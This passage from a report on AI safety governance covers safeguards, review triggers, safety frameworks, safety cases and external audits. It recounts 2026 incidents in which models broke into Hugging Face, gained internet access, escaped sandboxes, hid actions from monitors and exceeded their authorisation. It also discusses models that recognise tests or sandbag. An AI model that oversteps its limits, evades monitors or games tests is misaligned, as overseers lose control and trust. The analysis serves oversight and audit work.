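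Modification is the harder case, since an operator who can retrain a system can train it to stop refusing. If the system accepts every modification, its refusals offer no protection against a thief or a dishonest employee, but if it resists the modifications it considers wrong, it is no longer corrigible. The safer choice at present is to keep it corrigible and control who can modify it, for example by requiring two people to approve any retraining. That protects the public from one dishonest employee but not from a dishonest company, so the problem of concentrated power remains.

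The Consensus cites findings that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. A criminal can also split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. A business that builds an agent should therefore test its refusals, even if the model's developer has already tested them in conversation.

### How far layered safeguards multiply

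Suppose a developer has four safeguards, one for each principle, and each fails in 10 per cent of the cases where it is needed. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.1⁴ of cases, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all four. Each safeguard fails in 10 per cent of cases, so this shared cause arises in 1 per cent. The other failures still coincide only about once in 15,000 cases. All four safeguards therefore fail together about once in 100 cases, which is 100 times as often as before, although each safeguard is as reliable as it was.

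If *n* safeguards each fail with probability *p*, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, the chance that all *n* fail is roughly β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

When the safeguards share a common cause of failure, the third and fourth add almost no protection against all of them failing together. Adding a fifth with the same weakness would leave the chance of total failure at about 1 per cent, whereas adding one that the common cause did not affect would cut it to about 0.1 per cent, even if that safeguard also failed a tenth of the time.

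Amodei and colleagues noted that several reward functions may be harder to cheat than one, but that some bad behaviour could defeat all of them together. Safeguards based on the four principles could likewise fail together, and the most worrying common cause is a model that can recognise a test. During testing, it might write innocent reasoning, leave the sandbox alone, handle every injected fault properly and stop on command, then do none of this after release. The developer can also be a common cause. A company that is late for a launch may cut short its work on all four safeguards at once. If a company uses a single model to run the monitor, configure the sandbox and review the shutdown drill, all three share that model's blind spots.

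The developer can look for such causes by asking, for each pair of safeguards, what single event would disable both. The percentages in this example are invented, and few developers know the real ones. But anyone who multiplies such percentages to get a figure like one in 10,000 should have to show that someone looked for common causes first.

### When time or money is short

The least demanding safety measure is often to build a system that needs less protection. According to the Singapore Consensus, AI is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, a wide range of tasks and high ability. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy, and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only high ability in one narrow field, so both are easy to control. A developer that lacks the resources for strong safeguards can remove one of the three properties by having a person carry out the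 agent's suggestions, restricting it to one job or using a weaker model.

If the agent must still act by itself, the developer should begin with narrow permissions, a stop control outside the model and a log that the agent can't change. These are fairly easy to set up and don't depend on the model behaving well, and the developer can use the log to learn from whatever goes wrong. A developer that can't put even these in place should not let the agent touch anything that staff can't restore.

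After that, it makes sense to compare measures by how much harm each prevents per day of work. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Days of work | Yearly loss prevented | Loss prevented per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused passwords | 2 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Practise restoring the backup | 3 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Build a second monitor | 10 | $90,000 | $9,000 |

A team with ten days could build the second monitor and prevent $90,000 in losses. The other two measures would prevent $85,000 in losses and take only five days, leaving five for other work. If the second monitor would miss most of the same things as the first, $90,000 is an overestimate and the case for the other two measures is even stronger.

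This method works badly for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their probability well enough to rank them against lost passwords. The developer needs a fixed rule for those disasters that applies however well other work scores, such as not running hacking tests until the sandbox has passed its checks.

Time spent on the four principles is time not spent on other harms, and vice versa. Which work should come first depends on the system: tests for flattery and for harm to vulnerable users should probably come before a stronger sandbox for a companion chatbot that teenagers use, but the sandbox should come first for an agent that looks for security flaws.

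## Applying the principles inside a company

Someone in a company has to decide which safety work comes first and whether a project should continue. The team building the model is badly placed to decide whether to continue, because it has spent months on the model and will get the credit for releasing it. IEEE's committee also warned that cognitive biases can make researchers too optimistic about their own work.

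### A review board with triggers

The committee modelled its remedy on the review boards that oversee research in medicine and social science. It asked organisations building very capable AI to set up boards of impartial experts with varied knowledge, and to involve them continually from the start of each project. If a board first hears of a model when it is finished, it can delay the release but has had little chance to influence how the team built it. The committee said the boards would also give researchers peace of mind about their work and some protection from lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, already had review boards in 2016.

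The committee wanted organisations to decide in advance which events trigger a special review. Its examples were a system that dramatically outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly or shows a failure of corrigibility. A team that gets a surprising result has a strong incentive to explain it away, so the triggers have to be written down beforehand.

A failure of corrigibility is the easiest of these to define, since one confirmed case of a model interfering with an order to stop should be enough. To detect rapid self-improvement, a company could time a fixed research task that the model helps with, and call in the board if the time halves between reviews. The company needs to forecast a system's performance before it can say that the system has outperformed expectations.

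### Working through a trigger

Suppose a team trains a model in stages, using more computing power each time. Before one stage, it forecasts that the resulting model will score 50 on a test of hacking ability, with a 90 per cent range of 42 to 58. The model scores 71. Under the company's rule, the team can't start another stage until the board has reviewed the result, though it can go on testing the model it has.

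If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, this range implies a standard deviation of about 4.9, which puts 71 more than four standard deviations above the forecast. The chance of a score at least that high is about 1 in 130,000. The team was almost certainly wrong about the model or the test, and its plans for the next stage probably rest on the same mistake. That likely mistake is a reason to stop even if a score of 71 isn't dangerous in itself.

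The board should first check whether the test's answers may have leaked into the training data. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new version from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a similar check supports the score of 71, the board has to ask whether safeguards designed for a model that scores 50 are still adequate. It then approves the next stage, approves it with conditions or refuses, and gives its reasons in writing.

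The company also has to choose where to set the trigger. A limit of 58 is too low, because even a perfectly calibrated team would see a score above it in one test in 20. With 20 independent tests at each stage, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. A limit of 66, twice as far from the forecast, would produce a false alarm about once in 2,000 tests, or in 1 per cent of stages. The company could report scores between 58 and 66 to the board without stopping anything.

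A very low score should count too. A score of 29 would be as surprising as 71, and might be more worrying because Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

A team can avoid setting off this kind of trigger by forecasting a range of 20 to 80 every time, so the board should keep old forecasts and compare them with the results. About one result in ten should fall outside its 90 per cent range. If 30 in a row have fallen inside, the ranges are probably too wide.

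### Safety frameworks

Developers now make most of these decisions under safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies cover accountability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In an earlier edition, METR found that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

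A safety framework usually requires action when a model reaches a set level of ability, whereas a forecast trigger requires action when a model's abilities surprise the team. A company needs both, because a model can reach a dangerous level when the team predicted it would, or surprise the team while still far below that level.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group's members come from across the company, but they are not the impartial experts the IEEE committee had in mind.

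The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
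- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions also paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes that Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in how the company is run. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

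Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and it judges for itself whether it has one. It made the change because of competition, as Semafor (2026) reported under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

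There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops for six months and its rivals don't, the world may get equally dangerous models anyway, from companies that take fewer precautions. The careful company would also lose customers and some of its influence over how governments regulate AI.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic's condition can excuse every company at once. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each promises to pause only if it is six months ahead. Each can truthfully cite the other two as its reason for continuing, and none of them will ever have to pause, however dangerous their models become.

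AiNews quotes a similar escape clause from OpenAI, which says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm the facts rigorously first. Such a pledge still has some value, because the company has to claim publicly that the condition applies.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's first pause of the summer came after staff used a model trained for long tasks and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. The pause was unrelated to any capability threshold. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI cut off access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

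After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. On 7 August it decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait for more secure test environments, and safety research moved to them first.

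The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It put the model on sale on 3 September but reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

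The evidence for that conclusion was encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Filters and monitors still had to catch the 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. However, Astra's training had concentrated on this kind of restraint, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would respond to other kinds of temptation.

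OpenAI also gave Astra the Critical rating late. It has to protect a Critical model during its development, but it based the rating on tests of abilities that training had already produced. It had done better with biology in June 2025, when, by its own account, it set out extra safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold. A forecast before each stage of training would make such preparation routine.

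On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

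This is the best evidence so far that a company's internal process can stop a product. The problem was the model's behaviour, which a threshold based only on ability would have missed. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test for Astra, which a model must pass before more of the company's staff can use it. The decision was also easier than withdrawing a product, because OpenAI could keep selling the original Astra.

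OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had made repairs and had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

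The public learned of the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI claimed it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

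On 5 November, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws and offered only to vetted customers. Researchers had used it to find 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In practice, a Critical rating has restricted who can use a model's most dangerous abilities but has not prevented the release of either model.

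Two weeks later OpenAI described a three-stage process in which staff test a model in isolation, then use it inside the company, and then release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back. But it says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear who has to approve them. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to provide its own switch.

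### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for a developer to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

Suppose a company wants an agent to remove duplicate customer records. Its main claim is that in the next three months the agent will not cause the permanent loss of any record that the company needs. Three smaller claims support it:

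| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't damage the backup | Its password doesn't work on the backup server | It failed in all 200 attempts on a copy of the system |
| Staff can restore a deleted record | The backup keeps every deleted record for 30 days | Staff restored all 50 records in last month's drill |
| Staff will notice a wrong deletion within 30 days | A program compares each day's deletions with recent sales | It found 57 of the 60 wrong deletions that testers made |

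Setting these test results out as an argument reveals a problem that a busy manager might miss in a list, where each result looks respectable. The program missed 5 per cent of the wrong deletions, so if the agent wrongly deletes 40 records in three months, the company will probably lose about two of them for good. The main claim is therefore false as it stands. The company could improve the program, have a person approve deletions or make a weaker claim. Keeping the backup for longer would help only if somebody eventually noticed the missing records. The case also expires when anyone changes the agent's model or permissions.

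Such a case is harder to write for training, because the finished model does not exist when the run begins. The argument has to rest mainly on the sandbox, the monitors and repeated tests during the run. A promising result halfway through can't support a claim about the finished model unless the developer can show why the behaviour should last.

In September, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company called full safety cases a "north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected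 complexity.

OpenAI resumed training three days after it published the proposal, and in November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. An assessor should ask to see the safety case for that restart, check that it is dated before 1 October, and find out who was assigned to argue against it.

### Staff who raise concerns

The people most likely to spot a weak argument often work on the project. The IEEE committee wanted researchers to be free to speak to outsiders even if their laboratory was only falling behind the best safety practice. This goes further than ordinary whistleblower protection because the laboratory need not have broken any law.

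Disclosing a weakness to the whole field is hard in practice because it can help attackers and reveal trade secrets. A company can reduce this conflict by letting staff report to the review board without going through their managers, and by naming an outside body they can approach if the board does nothing. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, which TensorFeed describes as the first law of its kind in the United States, has protected some staff who report serious risks.

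In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for the ability to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories that Perez names include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An engineer who is alone in saying that this month's release isn't ready needs much more protection than an employee who signs a statement that their boss has also signed.

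An assessor can ask how many concerns staff raised in the past year, how quickly they got an answer and which decisions changed as a result. If a company with thousands of employees has received no reports, its staff probably don't know about the reporting channel or don't trust it.

### How internal review fails

Competition can weaken a threshold even when nobody edits the policy. Words such as "sufficiently" let a company accept a risk this year that it would have refused last year. The board can make this harder by writing down, before the tests, which results would stop the release.

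A company may also worry that its caution will benefit its rivals. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed training new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Companies do still pause without having pledged to, but their rivals can't count on them to do so.

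OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits as a solution. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect the gains from reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

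A board may see the danger but lack the power to stop the work. If management can reject the board's advice, the board has the least influence when the pressure to launch is greatest. The rule in the worked example avoids this by stopping the work automatically and requiring the board's approval to restart it. To restart without that approval, management would have to overrule the board openly, and the company could require it to record its reasons.

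Management can also weaken a review by reorganising the people who do it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An assessor should ask for the names of the people who do the work now, and ask whether any of them report to someone responsible for the launch.

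A powerful board can still make a bad decision if all its evidence comes from people who want to proceed. The Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The company has since agreed to admit four outside evaluators, though thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

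Evidence can be misleading even when everyone is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the team makes small changes that don't fix the problem and runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 67 per cent. The team could report only the pass without saying anything false, so the board needs the result of every attempt. It should also pay a separate group of staff to build the strongest case against going ahead.

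## Checking compliance from outside

Staff paid to argue against a release still work for the company that wants it. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether stated requirements were met. Developers accept the case for outside checks in principle, and OpenAI describes them as added protection against "self-confirmation". The harder questions are how much outsiders may see and how much of that they may publish.

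### The auditor's task in order

Suppose a developer has promised that no agent in a hacking test can reach the internet, and that staff check this before every test. An auditor would take these steps:

1. Fix the criteria. The auditor and the developer agree in writing which tests and months the audit covers, what counts as a breach and how many breaches mean failure. They should settle beforehand whether an indirect connection counts, because the developer will have a favourite answer once the results are in.
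2. Secure access. The auditor needs the network logs, the configuration of the test environments, the records of the checks and permission to interview the staff who make them. The contract should say what happens if the developer refuses a request.
3. Gather evidence of several kinds. The written procedure describes what staff should do, their checklists record what they say they did, and the network logs show what the machines did. The auditor can also leave a connection open in a dummy test and see whether anyone notices.
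4. Judge. For each criterion the finding should be "met", "not met" or "not enough evidence". Without the last option, a developer that withholds its logs would pass because nobody found a breach.
5. Report the findings, the method and whatever the auditor could not examine.
6. Follow up. The developer gets a date by which to fix each fault, and the auditor tests the repair.

METR (2026) followed much of this pattern when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on unpublished evidence. It published its original review and an updated one that took account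 of changes Anthropic planned to make. It also promised to update the review again if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

### Independence and access

Auditors need both access and independence, because a weakness in either can make an audit nearly worthless, however strong the other is. An auditor without access can only read what the company publishes, and one who isn't independent may understate the faults they find.

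Outside evaluators used to get access to models late and only briefly. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release, one reported more than three weeks and another more than two. That is enough time to test a finished model, but not to follow a model through training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss faults in the company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts support it. OpenAI never intended to release one of the models in that breach, so a check before release would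 not have included it.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a reason to soften criticism that could hurt their joint sales. Nonprofits can avoid this problem by using their own money, but that limits how many people they can send.

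An auditor also needs employees who will talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. They believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and interviews with frightened staff are poor evidence. An auditor should ask the company for a written promise not to punish anyone for answering questions.

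### Four kinds of outside check

| Form | Who examines | What comes out | Main weakness for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (IEEE CertifAIEd) | Assessors whom the IEEE has authorised | A certificate | The model may change after the assessment |
| Graded assessment (Joint Specification) | Assessors using a shared set of indicators | A grade on each of six principles | A good average can hide one bad grade |
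| Government testing | Public bodies such as AISI | Test results, some of them published | Little time, and the developer controls access |
| Embedded evaluation | Outsiders working inside the company | A published report | The company sets the terms |

CertifAIEd is the IEEE's programme for certifying AI systems against ethical criteria such as transparency, accountability and privacy. In 2024 the IEEE combined it with two European schemes to make the Joint Specification. The IEEE Standards Association says the specification gives AI systems grades, rather than a pass or fail, for human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. It is meant as the basis for a European "AI Trust" label.

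Separate grades are more informative than one certificate, provided nobody averages them. A system with top marks for everything except robustness would have an excellent average but might still delete a customer's database. The first two principles and transparency overlap with the IEEE committee's practical demands, but isolation during development has no separate grade.

When the association announced the specification, 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as CertifAIEd assessors. Their training prepares them to assess a company that has built a recruitment tool on someone else's model, but it would not by itself equip them to find out whether the most capable "frontier" models can evade their monitors.

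Government testers have more of that expertise, and they don't need the developer's fees. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced figures on monitorability that buyers could not have got from a certificate. But government testers can still depend on the developer's cooperation. AISI had little time, and OpenAI restricted how it could process the model's reasoning.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

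On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such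 as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to begin in early December, and Apollo gave no start date. The published terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
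|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of employees | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Apollo can publish its conclusions | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company may keep out | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Some of the supporting evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |

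All three evaluators may tell the public how such limits affected their work. This right is valuable because readers can interpret "we found no problem" differently if they know the evaluator could not see the relevant logs.

Even METR's narrow exceptions could matter. Astra's looped architecture was one suspected reason its reasoning became harder to monitor, and a similar fact about a Claude model would fall into a category that Anthropic can ask METR to remove. METR could say that something was missing and whether it agreed with the removal, but not what had been removed.

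The restriction on Transluce is more serious because it may not publish results about unreleased models, and the models behind OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 included unreleased research models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the people who oversee OpenAI will learn of any fault even if the public does not. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot and will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

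Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. They will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' written reasoning. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. This makes it harder for Apollo to hear from employees who dissent.

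METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI, on alignment and monitoring, around the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work is closer to technical help than to an audit, though Goodfire will publish its findings.

Thezvi points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord and left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The criticism is fair based on the published terms, at least for this first phase.

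Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that bank supervision has whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people can't read everything, but they can still do a sound audit of a few well-chosen promises if they report which ones they left out. The bank comparison is also weak because bank inspectors have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

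### What three new state laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, will require some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

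Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies. The signed report must cover whether the company substantially complied, how it departed from the requirements, how good its internal controls are, and what conflicts of interest the auditor has. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

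The auditor mainly checks whether the company has written, published and followed its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, responds to incidents and handles models that get round oversight, but the company chooses the thresholds. A company that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The auditor can criticise weak internal controls, which helps, but can't fail a company for promising too little.

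The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other AI law in the United States required a third-party audit. Federal legislators had circulated a draft that would license verification organisations, and Virginia had ordered a study of the idea. Two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September regulate auditors but do not require developers to commission audits.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of a company's compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not assess their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The report must state what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access,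 and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. State-licensed accountants can meet most of these conditions by following their profession's rules.

The other law creates a more select category, "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, and working groups will help to identify standards. Under an early draft, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have started by presuming that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that provision, so companies have less to gain by seeking verification, and a weak certificate can't protect them in court.

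### Scoring companies against their promises

Outsiders with no access to a company can still compare its public record with its promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues did this for 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

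Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. A company with well-protected weights may score zero because it says nothing about its security, and a company could also earn marks for describing a precaution that its staff ignore.

Newer scorecards share this limit. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects its training data from websites and explaining how site owners can refuse. OpenAI would have earned the point whether or not the program honored those refusals.

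METR got a closer look at what companies do in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks from AI agents working inside them. Each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the exceptions it lists, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR assessed risk and did not score the companies on their promises, but a scorecard with the same access would be far more useful than one based on websites.

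### How many runs to examine

An auditor with access to the logs has to decide how many to read. Suppose that agents break a rule in 1 per cent of logged runs. The chance that *n* runs drawn at random are all clean is then 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so the auditor must read at least 299 runs.

| Share of runs with a breach | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
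|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an auditor reads 299 randomly chosen runs and finds no breaches, they can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below 1 per cent. In a company with a million runs, there could still be almost 10,000 breaches. At the rate Anthropic first found in its own hacking tests, 6 in 141,006, the auditor would have to read about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. Random reading is a bad way to look for rare, serious breaches. A better method is to search every log with software, then read a random sample of the logs it didn't flag to estimate how many breaches it misses.

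The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor notices only half of them, the detectable rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the sample must grow to 598. No sample, however large, will reveal a breach that left no log. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. The auditor should compare the logs with a record that the agents can't alter, such as network traffic or the cloud company's bills.

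Convenient samples can also miss breaches. If a developer has 100 projects of 1,000 runs each and every breach is in one project, an auditor who picks three projects and reads 100 runs from each has only a 3 per cent chance of sampling the project with the breaches. Drawing 300 runs at random from the whole list would raise that chance to 95 per cent. The developer should first hand over a complete list of runs, and the auditor should then draw the sample from it.

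The runs must also come from the setting the auditor wants to know about. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, the auditor can't tell from 299 clean test runs how it behaves with customers.

### Auditing without settled criteria

At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. According to Citizen Portal, she said that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that registering auditors without them would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

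Bennett has the stronger argument about this comparison. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to write. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards yet cover how a frontier model should respond to shutdown. California's law requires recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors must print their registration number on every advertisement, and many clients will mistake it for an endorsement, even though the state will add a notice that registration is not one.

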